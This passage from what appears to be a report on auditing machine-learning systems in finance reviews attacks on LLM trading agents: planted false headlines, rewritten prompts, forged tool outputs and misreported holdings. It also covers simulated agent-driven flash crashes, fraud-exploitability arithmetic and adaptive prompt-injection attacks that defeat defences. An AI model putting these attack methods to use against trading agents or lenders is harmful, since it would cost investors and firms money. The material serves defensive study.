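The researchers never tested the star on true breaking news. The 9%, which looks like the study's best result for defenders, could therefore mean either that the star distinguishes true news from false or that it is slow to react to any news. The researchers argue that a true report and a false one can read exactly alike. If so, an arrangement that doesn't act on the false report probably wouldn't act on the true one either. Their estimate of almost no false alarms comes from ordinary news, on which the agent traded only one of the eight stocks.

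### What each study lets the attacker touch

The attacker in *Fake News, Real Crashes* can only post text where the agent will read it. Other researchers assume a more capable attacker, which makes their results hard to compare.

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) describes an attack on a trading system that combines a price forecast with sentiment scores, which language models produce from headlines. Wang and Saxena report that the attacker alters one day of headlines with look-alike characters and hidden text that a person wouldn't notice. The attack lowered yearly returns by up to 17.7 percentage points. It is closer to the small perturbations used against image models than to a hoax, and cleaning up unusual characters might stop it.

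*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets an attacker add altered news every day, write to part of a trading agent's prompt, and learn which earlier changes affected the agent's decisions. The alterations are small, such as a changed figure or cause, and a filter keeps only those that stay close to the original story and are hard to detect. Over 60 days of Bitcoin trading in 2023, the attack changed 16 of 60 decisions (26.67%), while the best rival method changed 13. Without access to the prompt, the attack still changed 14, so most of its effect came from the news.

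Those differences are small enough to be due to chance. The agent also remembers earlier days, so one changed decision can lead to others. Liu and colleagues don't report how often two undisturbed runs would differ. The agent's returns again show that changed decisions are a poor measure of losses. It gained 23.50% when undisturbed, 22.27% under the attack, and between 39.86% and 52.73% under the three rival attacks.

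*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest by assuming an attacker inside the operator's own system. The attacker can plant false news, falsify the output of the agent's data tools, rewrite its prompts, forge its trading records and misreport its holdings. The paper tests an adaptive agent, which chooses its own tools, and a procedural one, which follows fixed stages. Each traded about 100 stocks for one month, starting with $5,000.

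| Attack | Adaptive agent's return | Procedural agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.81% | 0.91% |
| False news | 5.26% | 5.83% |
| Rewritten prompt | 0.89% | 0.57% |
| Forged trading records | 1.88% | −0.17% |
| Misreported holdings | 9.83% | −61.02% |

The procedural agent collapsed because the attacker made it appear that the agent always held some of a stock. The agent kept selling shares it didn't have, which built up a large bet against the stock while the market rose. A cap on position size, checked against the broker's own records, would have stopped the selling early.

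The other results are hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues describe 5.83% under false news as close to the procedural agent's normal return, but elsewhere they give its normal return as 0.91%. If the lower figure is right, false news multiplied the agent's profit by about six. The adaptive agent also did better when its holdings were misreported. The experiment covered a single month, left out trading costs and didn't measure how much repeated runs vary, so it can't separate the effect of an attack from luck. The collapse is too large to be explained by luck, but it required an attacker who had already broken in.

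### Fifteen designs and seven code releases

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, September 2026) uses a framework called FARSIGHT to assess the protections around the model in trading agents. It rates 15 published academic designs on nine criteria. Four concern market stress: anticipating a crash, reacting quickly, containing losses and recovering. The other five concern attacks on the agent's information, prompts, tools and memory, and the harm a hijacked agent could do to others.

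None of the 15 designs earned full credit on any of the four stress criteria, and 39 of the 60 ratings gave no credit. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. None describes a system that both records where a news item came from and requires a second source before acting on it.

A control missing from a research paper may still exist in a working product, as the researchers note. Their ratings also involve subjective judgement, although they say their scoring rules leave no room for it. A language model that applied the same criteria disagreed with them on 53% of the judgements.

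Seven of the designs have published code, which the researchers also checked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the code three times, and the researchers verified the labels with automated searches and by reading the lines on which the runs disagreed. No release enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. QuantAgent's release lacks the risk agent that its paper describes. Two releases run code on the user's computer that the language model has written, without isolating it, so a planted headline could in principle cause harmful code to run there.

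None of the seven releases can place an order either. They recommend trades or replay old prices. Anyone connecting one to a broker would have to add the ordering code and could add limits at the same time. The audit is a warning to people who connect one without adding limits.

### What three newer models did with a headline

To estimate the cost of the missing controls, Wang and Saxena first asked three models what to do with 300 shares after various price movements. In half the cases, they added a false, unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in every such case, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77%. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares.

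A false report of the same kind changed only 29% of decisions in *Fake News, Real Crashes*. The models differ, but so do the agents' starting holdings, which matter because an agent with no shares mostly can't sell on bad news the way one with 300 shares can. A success rate for false news means little unless the auditor also reports what the agent owned.

The researchers then replayed the old hoaxes. All three models sold everything after reading the Emulex press release. DeepSeek and Gemini also nearly always sold after reading the Associated Press report, while Luna nearly always held and usually replied that the news needed confirmation.

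That Gemini result is for a version without the president's name. With the name included, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. It had apparently learned about the event in training. An audit based on famous hoaxes may therefore test a model's memory of them, which does not help it detect a new one.

### Four hundred agents and three controls

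The simulated market has one stock, with a true value of 100 dollars per share. Each agent owns 300 shares, makes a decision every four minutes, and buys or sells as often as the real models did. Other traders buy when the price drops below 100 dollars and sell when it rises above that. The researchers call a fall to at least 5% below the true value a flash crash.

One false headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more. Even without an attacker, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened a crash with an outside cause from 9.2% to 17.3%, because they often sold when the price fell and their positions were losing money.

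The researchers tested three controls that work outside the model. An automatic halt freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, and caps the shares it can hold. A source check stops agents from acting on a headline until a second source confirms it. The researchers also modelled the pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

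| Control | False headline | Large sale, no attacker | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit and share cap | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The halt worked in all three cases because it depends only on the price. The source check worked perfectly against the false headline, but only because the researchers assumed that no second source would repeat it. When the check failed for half of the agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. The exchange pause never began after the headline because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes, and the five-minute average the exchange uses as its reference fell along with the price.

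The loss limit stops the agent from trading but does not sell its shares. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary stop-loss, which sells the shares at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. A stop-loss can protect a single investor, but with many agents using one, each wave of sales pushed more of them past their thresholds.

Halts can also be triggered by mistake. This happened an average of 0.6 times per calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Gemini agents.

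### From the simulation to real markets

The size of these crashes follows largely from the assumptions. The other traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar that the price is below 100. If agents sell s shares a second, the price falls until the buyers can absorb them:

fall = s / 80

The headline reaches 14 in 15 of the 400 agents. They each sell 300 shares over 240 seconds, a combined rate of about 467 shares a second, which gives a calculated fall of $5.83. The simulated fall was deeper because the orders came in lumps and because prices moved more per share as the market became volatile. When the researchers removed the volatility effect or doubled the other traders' buying, 200 agents never caused a crash.

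The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends on the market's depth and the agents' timing, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how many would endanger a real stock. The 400 agents together own $12 million of shares in what the researchers describe as a thinly traded stock, and a market ten times deeper required ten times as many agents. When agents made decisions at different intervals of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 caused one in 97%. The simulation also doesn't include anyone phoning the company, publishing a denial or recognising the hoax.

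The mechanism is the more reliable finding. The measured models sell whole positions on one unverified report, and if enough of them hold the same stock, their sales can arrive faster than buyers do. When Luna made live decisions in 15 check runs, the crash rate hardly changed. The comparison of controls is also informative because it uses the same market throughout, but the researchers gave each control to all the agents at once. A single careful firm would protect its own account without preventing the crash.

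### How widely people use these agents

Trading agents became available to private investors in 2026. Robinhood, an American broker, lets customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood had more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September. Interactive Brokers and Public.com have also introduced agent products.

These figures don't show how many agents trade without their owner's approval, how many read social media, or how much money they control. In a simulated market five times deeper than the original, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash. That is about 1% of Robinhood's reported accounts, but they would all have to hold the same stock and follow the same model. TradingAgents has over 100,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The stars indicate interest more than use, since the published code can't send orders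 to a broker.

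## When a weakness can be exploited for gain

A hoaxer whose false headline makes trading agents sell earns nothing from those sales. To profit, the hoaxer must have bet on a fall beforehand, close the bet before the company denies the story, and keep the money. A weakness in a loan or fraud model is also worth something only to a person who can turn a wrong decision into money. Calling it exploitable therefore means accepting five premises:

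1. A valid input flips the model's decision to a wrong one.
2. A real party controls that input.
3. That party can find the input with the knowledge and tries they have.
4. The decision survives later checks.
5. The gain exceeds the cost and the expected penalty.

A laboratory attack usually establishes the first premise and assumes some of the others.

### Evidence for each premise

A single record can establish the first premise, but the auditor has to submit it in the form in which real records arrive. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) explains why, using the example of programs that monitor network traffic for break-ins. Such a program computes fields from the raw traffic, such as the largest packet size, and then processes them again for the model, so the attacker's change has to survive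 both steps. Similarly, if a card thief lowers a payment by 40 cents to get under a model's threshold, but the bank rounds amounts to whole euros before scoring them, the model may receive the same amount as before. The premise also fails if the bank has retrained the model since the test, or if the new decision is correct, as it may be when a borrower truthfully asks for a smaller loan.

To check the second premise, the auditor needs to know who can write to each field, which the bank's system records should show. Some attacks assume that the attacker has a lot of control. The attack that Nehemya and colleagues tested on price forecasts requires a dishonest broker or a break-in at the data feed. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines a published attack on software that flags improper access to hospital records, in which the attacker is a doctor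 or nurse with full access to the detector. Eykholt and colleagues object that this would require help from technical staff, who could bypass the detector altogether. Similarly, a bank employee who can copy a credit model may have easier ways to steal.

Testing the third premise requires a trial in which the testers have only the attacker's knowledge and number of tries. The hospital attack would probably fail such a trial. Even the partial-knowledge version assumes that the attacker knows roughly 24,700 entries in a week's access log, while a doctor who saw 20 patients every day would know about 140.

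Grosse and colleagues asked their 271 practitioners how many times an outsider can query their system, then compared the answers with the smallest number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Tries allowed | Share of practitioners | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
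| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The other 19.1% didn't answer. Ten of the 11 attacks need at most 1,000 tries, and about 24% of the practitioners reported a system that allows at least that many. Only about 13 of the 271 practitioners worked in finance or insurance, so the survey is weak evidence about banks.

Counting queries can also mislead, because an attack that uses fewer queries may take longer. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to finish, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A fraudster who values speed might prefer the third-place team's approach.

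To test the fourth premise, the auditor has to send the record through the whole process or follow it by hand. In Cartella and colleagues' live test, most of the altered payments got a lower risk score, but few passed without a human check. Facebook's spam filter, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has four layers, and a spammer has to get past all of them. The outer layers block attacks that depend on many attempts, and few messages reach the deep-learning layer behind them. The response is also delayed, so a spammer may not learn which message caused it. Some checks happen after the decision, as when a bank recalls a payment the next morning.

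The fifth premise is a calculation:

expected profit per attempt = p·G − C − q·F

Here p is the chance that an attempt pays, G is the gain, C is the cost, q is the chance of a penalty and F is the penalty's cost to the attacker. An auditor can use prices on criminal markets, court records and the bank's recovered losses to help estimate these. The premise can fail even if the attack often works, because a fraudster may be unable to move the money out of the account.

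### Fifty attempts at 4.5% each

Suppose a fraudster applies for loans under invented identities. An application has a 0.6 chance of passing the lender's validity rules. If it does, the model approves it with a chance of 0.5. Half of the approved applications then pass the identity check, and in 0.3 of those cases the money leaves before the lender cancels the loan. The chance that one attempt pays is

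0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.045

Each figure is the chance of passing a stage among the applications that reached it, so multiplying them is correct even if two checks use the same documents.

A lender might find 4.5% reassuring. But if the fraudster makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one pays is

1 − (1 − 0.045)⁵⁰ = 0.90

The fraudster can still lose money overall. If 4.5% of attempts succeed, a successful loan pays 2,000 and each attempt costs 60 in documents and time, the average profit is 90 − 60 = 30 per attempt. A 1% chance per attempt of a 5,000 penalty subtracts 50, leaving an average loss of 20.

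The 90% figure depends on independence, meaning that one attempt has no effect on the next. A lender can break this by linking attempts, for example by noticing that several applications came from the same phone. Suppose that after each failure there is a chance d that the lender makes the link and refuses everything else the fraudster sends. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is then

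p · (1 − rᴺ) / (1 − r), with r = (1 − p)(1 − d)

If d is 5%, the chance falls from 90% to 48%. If d is 20%, the chance falls to 19%, and further attempts hardly help because the lender has almost certainly blocked the fraudster by then.

Attempts can also fail together even when none is detected. Suppose the model's 0.5 means there is an even chance that the fraudster's trick works on this model every time, and otherwise it never works. The average chance per attempt is still 4.5%, but 50 attempts now give only about a 50% chance of any success. Learning raises the chance instead, since a card thief who discovers which payments pass does better on later tries. Independence is most realistic for fifty unconnected people who each try once, and linking their attempts wouldn't stop them.

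Eykholt and colleagues measured how much linking queries helps, though on an image classifier. Without linking, a black-box attack fooled a hardened classifier in all 100 trials, after about 72 queries on average. They then added a detector that compared each query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm when two were nearly alike, and the attack succeeded in 13 of 100 trials. When the attacker padded the queries with harmless ones, it succeeded in 23, but the successful attempts took about 110 rounds instead of three. Eykholt and colleagues say that longer padding makes the attack succeed almost every time but requires more queries, and that an attacker with several accounts could also evade a detector that checks each account separately.

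Linking would probably raise more false alarms at a lender, because honest applicants also send nearly identical forms when they correct a mistake. Some of the loan officers' repeated entries were honest corrections.

### The case that laboratory attacks overstate the risk

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients. They also ran the phishing study that Vassilev and colleagues describe, and note that the crude tricks it uncovered have been known for decades. In July 2022, the commercial detector in that study gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages (Vassilev and colleagues give 4,600), most of which were unlike anything in its training data.

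Academic research on attacks against machine learning has focused on deep learning, but most models used by lenders and card issuers are based on decision trees. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 concerned attacks on machine learning. Of those 88, 78 dealt only with deep learning, and only three gave any cost in dollars.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It cites Apruzzese and co-workers for this rather than reporting a separate search. It adds that the most practical attacks are blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model and no queries. elShehaby and Matrawy found that continually retraining a detector can weaken gradient attacks even if the training data contain no adversarial examples.

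Grosse and colleagues' survey partly supports this case. Only 4.1% of the practitioners reported giving outsiders the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, but a substantial share, 34.6%, reported giving the access needed for a black-box one. Both figures cover only the access that practitioners know about, and the researchers note that the real exposure may be higher.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most firms should leave the model as it is and add controls around it. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, s the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by hardening the model against them. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the hardened model is wrong about attacks only as often as about anything else, and that all errors cost the same. Hardening then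 pays, before the cost of the extra training, only if

z < A · s

With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Few hardened models lose so little.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that equal costs are a poor assumption for loan fraud. A borrower approved by an honest mistake may repay, or a court may make them, while a fraudster may already have sent the money abroad. If an attack costs 20 times as much as an ordinary error, the same calculation would justify losing up to 16 points of accuracy to harden the model. The calculation also assumes a fixed share of attacks, although a profitable trick is likely to attract more fraudsters.

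The controls they recommend are more persuasive than the calculation. A firm can make people register before they use the model, add simple rules written by staff, or retrain often enough that an attack soon stops working. It can also have experts check a random sample of decisions to estimate s. For a lender, one such control would be asking for a payslip, which works against a false income whether the applicant guessed the figure or computed it.

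Raff and colleagues include banks and other financial institutions among the exceptions to their advice against hardening models, because the rewards for attackers are high and the attacks are continuous. They advise these firms to assess their models, harden the riskiest ones and also change the surrounding process.

### Why this is limited reassurance for a bank

People can exploit a model for gain without using gradients, although much of this evidence concerns attackers who do use them. Loan officers got past a credit model by entering different figures, and Kenyans in an experiment changed their calls and texts once an app showed them its rule. Auditors can also test models without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, but otherwise follows the same strategy as a gradient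 attack.

The phishing data would also miss any page that fooled the detector completely. The 9,000 pages were those the detector was uncertain about, and a page that fooled it completely would have received a confident score. Strong adversarial examples are designed to get such a score.

Incident records are similarly limited. A false loan application doesn't show how its figures were chosen, so a lender that uncovers the fraud usually can't tell whether they came from a program or a guess. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that commercial systems are closed and that attackers may be using gradients after all. They conclude in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Firms have little reason to publish their failures, because the details could embarrass them and teach other fraudsters. Even the Luxembourg bank that let researchers attack its overdraft model didn't allow them to name the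 model's fields.

Poor tests can hide weaknesses as well as exaggerate them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) re-examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and bypassed seven of them. Some defences make gradients useless to a standard attack without removing the weakness, so the attack fails and the model looks safe. FraudBench showed a similar error on loan data, where filtering out invalid records after the attack hid almost all the feasible ones.

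The sceptics' strongest evidence therefore concerns only one way of meeting the third premise. It gives good reason to doubt that many fraudsters run PGD, but much less reason to doubt that a fraudster with some experience could find the same weakness in a few dozen tries.

### Recorded cases

MITRE, an American research organisation that maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, cites an attack that deceived a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, with losses of over $77 million (MITRE, 2023). According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, two people in China set up a shell company in 2018, got into the Shanghai government's tax system and sent invoices to supposed clients. Eykholt and colleagues report that the pair used photographs of other people and a deepfake app, and describe the attack as closer to brute force because the system apparently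 allowed unlimited attempts without penalty.

The first four premises clearly held, at least for a time. The amount of the gain is less certain. According to AVID's record, the two collected $77 million, while Eykholt and colleagues describe a company that issued fake tax invoices. If $77 million was the total written on the invoices, the fraudsters may have made much less. Neither account mentions their punishment, so the fifth premise is probable but not proven.

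Raff and colleagues examined eight cases, mostly from ATLAS, that others had presented as real-world attacks. The tax office case is the only one in which anyone took money. The researchers think the office could have prevented much of it with controls outside machine learning, such as registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key.

Another of the eight involves Proofpoint's spam filter. Eykholt and colleagues explain that the filter attached its scores to the emails it scanned, and researchers used those scores to train a substitute model and evade the filter. Raff and colleagues point out that other parts of the detection system were still working, so the fourth premise was never shown to hold.

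Financial firms must verify the identity of new customers, a process known as "know your customer" (KYC). Many do it remotely, by comparing a live image of the customer's face with an identity document. ATLAS includes two recent cases involving deepfakes in these checks, but they provide less evidence than their labels suggest.

PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS data, labels the first an "incident". In October 2024, researchers at Cato CTRL identified ProKYC, a tool that its sellers market to criminals for opening accounts at firms such as cryptocurrency exchanges. But the record describes what a bad actor "could" do with the tool, and its summary mentions no specific account or loss. The sale is still useful evidence about the third premise and about cost. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who says that the expensive part of an attack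 is building a tool that produces varied attacks, rather than the optimisation. A seller can spread that expense over many buyers, who don't need to understand how the tool works.

The second case is an exercise by iProov, a company that sells identity checks. iProov (2025) announced that its own testers had confirmed a "critical, high-risk vulnerability" in remote verification. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reports that the testers got past the check in a test environment. The final step in PromptRiskDB's copy of the record is that the researchers "could then have caused financial harm". Whether they could have depends on what the bank does after opening an account. It might, for example, hold large transfers from new customers for several days. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) warns that remote checks give attackers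 more opportunities, particularly where the checks are entirely automated or unsupervised.

The table sorts these cases by premise. It also includes Timber Hill, the trading program that two Norwegian day traders outwitted.

| Case | Valid input flips decision | Party controls input | Party can find it | Survives later checks | Gain exceeds cost and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax office | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Probable, amount unclear |
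| Timber Hill | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown, before legal costs |
| Proofpoint | Shown | Shown | Shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| iProov's test | Shown in a test | Shown in a test | Shown for specialists | Not shown | Not shown |
| ProKYC | Claimed by sellers | Probable | Probable | Not shown | Not shown |

Both profitable schemes worked without gradients, by repeatedly manipulating an automatic system that kept responding, for months in Timber Hill's case. Two cases are far too few to estimate how common such schemes are, and these may be known because they were unusually large or ended in court. But they suggest that auditors should examine who would notice a run of odd decisions as carefully as they test whether the model can be pushed into a single one.

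### Grading a finding

An auditor should report, for each premise, whether they confirmed it, refuted it or didn't test it. A single severity score doesn't show this, and readers tend to mistake an untested premise for a refuted one. If the bank also needs a short label, the auditor can base it on how many premises they confirmed.

| Grade | What the auditor has shown | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
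| Model weakness | A valid record gets a wrong decision | Find out who controls the fields |
| Reachable | A named kind of attacker can produce the record with realistic knowledge and tries | Limit the tries or verify the field |
| Passes all checks | The wrong decision also gets through every later control | Repair the model or the process |
| Exploitable | The attacker can expect a profit | Repair it urgently and search past records for earlier use |
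| Observed | Someone has already gained | Stop the loss, then investigate |

The grade depends on both the weakness and the attacker. The search of the Luxembourg overdraft model needed far more scores than a customer could get, so for a customer the finding is at most a model weakness. It might be reachable for an employee who had a copy of the model and could also change the fields. The fourth premise is plausible for both attackers, because staff didn't review approvals beforehand, but nobody tested the fifth.

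ATLAS now has something similar. CTID, MITRE's centre for threat research, lists a "Technique Maturity filter" among the catalogue's new features, and PromptRiskDB marks a technique used in the tax fraud as "realized". A bank can use that rating to decide what to test first, but can't copy it into the audit report, because it describes the technique in general and doesn't show whether it works on the bank's own system.

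Auditors will often lack good figures for the fifth premise, in which case they can report the break-even success rate. For the loan fraudster, costs and the expected penalty come to 110 per attempt and a success pays 2,000, so the scheme is profitable if more than 5.5% of attempts succeed. The estimated success rate was 4.5%. Raising the last of the four chances from 0.3 to 0.4 would bring it to 6%, so an auditor who had only guessed that chance shouldn't call the weakness unexploitable.

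The report should also name any control that keeps a finding's grade low. Grosse and colleagues advise against basing security assessments on settings that are easy to change. If the only thing preventing someone from exploiting a weakness is the lender's limit of three applications a day from one device, anyone who proposes raising that limit should have to regrade the finding.

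## How much a passed audit proves

When an audit finds no successful attack, the bank knows only that the attacks the auditors tried failed. How much that is worth knowing depends on the audit's coverage, which is the part of the possible inputs, attackers, system components and conditions that the auditors examined.

### Five kinds of coverage

The retrained overdraft forest in Luxembourg passed its test, with no successful attack on 4,000 requests. The table shows what that test covered.

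| Coverage of | What it measures | The overdraft test |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Which of the possible records the auditors tried | Altered copies of 4,000 refused requests, with 16 of 46 fields changeable |
| Attack methods | Which ways of searching for a bad record they used | One genetic search, whose earlier results the researchers had used for retraining |
| Attackers | Whose knowledge, control and number of tries they assumed | Someone who knows the fields and rules and can get about 400,000 scores per request |
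| System | Which steps between the raw data and the final action they included | The forest, but not the employee who handles refusals |
| Time | Which model versions, customers and economic conditions they included | One version and one set of past requests |

Good coverage of one kind doesn't make up for poor coverage of another. The researchers could have tested 40,000 requests without learning how well the forest withstands a different search, and on loan data, training against gradient attacks gave almost no protection against salt-and-pepper noise. An auditor also can't combine the five kinds into a single percentage, because even when the possible records can be counted, nobody can list every attack method or kind of attacker.

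### 95 trillion records or 4,750 pairs

Even for inputs, the percentage depends on what the auditor counts. Suppose an applicant can change 20 fields, and each can take five values. The number of different records is

5²⁰ = 95,367,431,640,625

At a million scores a second, trying them all would take three years.

Software testers often aim, more modestly, to try every pair of values in every two fields. There are 190 ways to choose two fields from 20, and each choice allows 25 pairs of values, for a total of 190 × 25 = 4,750 pairs. Each record covers 190 of them. If the auditors draw 300 records at random, they have about a 98% chance of covering every pair. They could then truthfully report 100% coverage of pairs, even though they had tested only about 0.0000000003% of the possible records.

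The more useful figure depends on how many fields a weakness involves. If the model goes wrong only when certain fields all have particular values, these are the chances of finding the weakness with 300 random records:

| Fields that must match | Share of all records | Chance that 300 random records include one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 1 in 125 | 91% |
| 4 | 1 in 625 | 38% |
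| 5 | 1 in 3,125 | 9% |
| 6 | 1 in 15,625 | 2% |

A decision tree six levels deep can check six different fields before it returns a score, so an audit that covers every pair of field values may leave many of the tree's paths untested.

Tree models give the same score to all records that fall between the same thresholds. With four thresholds in each of 20 fields, the model divides all possible records into 5²⁰ regions, however many values each field can take. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) use this property to estimate how many regions are fragile, meaning that changing only certain chosen fields can lead to another region with a very different score. Their program, XCount, estimates the number within a stated margin of error without visiting every region. They ran it on 3,194 test problems, with ensembles of 10 to 100 trees.

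Naik and colleagues were concerned with fairness, so they chose fields such as age or race. An auditor could instead choose fields that the applicant can change. The result would still be a count of regions, not customers, and a region may contain thousands of applicants or only records that could never exist.

### Three thousand tests without a failure

Random tests do allow one precise claim. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

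(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, an auditor who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

The claim holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If the auditors sampled last year's applications, it covers only similar applications. An attacker doesn't choose records at random and needs to find only one that fails. In the example with 20 fields, a failure rate of 0.1% would still leave 95 billion bad records.

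In the overdraft study, random search failed all 4,000 times, which by the rule of three puts its success rate below 0.075%. CoEvA2 succeeded on the same requests at more than 100 times that limit. The two results are compatible because the limit applies only to random search.

Auditors can still apply the rule to a directed attack if they draw the starting records at random and run the whole attack on each one. CoEvA2 failed on 4,000 requests after the retraining, which was evidence that it would succeed on fewer than 0.075% of similar requests with the same number of tries. The cases must also be independent. If 3,000 test payments come from 100 customers, the real uncertainty may be much larger than the 0.1% the rule gives.

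### Counting neurons

Researchers have tried to measure test coverage inside neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. The idea comes from code coverage in software testing, which is the share of a program's code that the tests have run.

A neuron is easy to activate, though. Suppose one neuron computes the credit score from the earlier example, 4x₁ − 3x₂, and becomes active above 1. Any well-paid applicant activates it, but the auditor learns nothing about applicants who score 0.99 and could exceed 1 with a small lie. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all of a network's neurons. It also reports that unusual behaviour can remain undiscovered after coverage reaches 100%.

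*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) tested whether sets of tests with higher coverage reveal more faults. It included finer coverage measures, such as whether the tests reach each part of a neuron's usual output range, and concluded that coverage is "not a good indicator of fault detection". *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives its conclusion in its title. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) found that using coverage to decide which tests to run first was neither effective nor efficient.

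*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) disagrees in part. It criticizes older measures for treating neurons separately and reducing their activity to a few states. Its own measure, NLC, is based on how a whole layer responds, and correlates with a test set's ability to reveal faults. That evidence comes from the paper that proposed NLC, but some of the negative results also come from researchers promoting a rival method. Most of this work concerns image networks. High neuron coverage is poor evidence that a credit model is safe, though low coverage may mean the tests were too few or too similar.

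Counting the leaves of a tree model, the groups at the ends of its branches, has the same weakness. An ensemble of 100 trees, each six levels deep, has up to 6,400 leaves, and 64 well-chosen records might reach them all. But the score depends on the combination of leaves that a record reaches. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) gives the number of combinations as 2 to the power of the depth times the number of trees, here 2⁶⁰⁰, which has 181 digits. Many of these combinations are impossible because they require, for example, an income both above and below 50,000.

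### Attacks designed against the defence

A defence may pass a test only because it stops the particular attack the testers used, so they also need to try an adaptive attack, one designed to defeat that defence.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, tested nine defences for image classifiers. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, and six of those failed completely and one partly. Four of the seven, when used alone, left the classifier with 0% accuracy under attack. The other two defences relied on adversarial training, and the better of them kept 47% accuracy.

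A bank could build such a defence by accident if it rounds every amount to whole euros before scoring. The score then stays the same until the amount rounds to a different euro, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the amount. PGD fails because of the rounding, so an auditor who reports the failure has learned nothing about the model. Athalye and colleagues solve this by keeping the rounding when they compute the score and ignoring it when they compute the direction of the next step. This works because a rounded amount is so close to the original that the direction is nearly right.

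They also list signs of a faulty test: random changes find attacks that a gradient method missed, an attack without access to the model's internals beats one with full access, or allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate. The last sign appeared in the fraud test where recall stayed at 0.56 however far the researchers shifted the payments. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) adds that an adaptive attack should nearly always do much better than one that ignores the defence. If it doesn't, the testers have probably adapted it badly.

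*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls tests without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". But *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that many academic evaluations of prompt injection defences still use only non-adaptive attacks.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on agents built on language models. The fixed attacks used texts written in advance, while the adaptive attacks revised the text based on how the defended agent responded. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, few fixed attacks succeeded against the defences that best resisted them, but adaptive attacks on the same defences succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which adaptive attacks got past eight and twelve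 published defences, respectively.

The prompt injections against the GPT-4o-mini trading agent were also fixed texts, so a persistent attacker who could see the agent's trades might do considerably better.

### Proof inside a stated region

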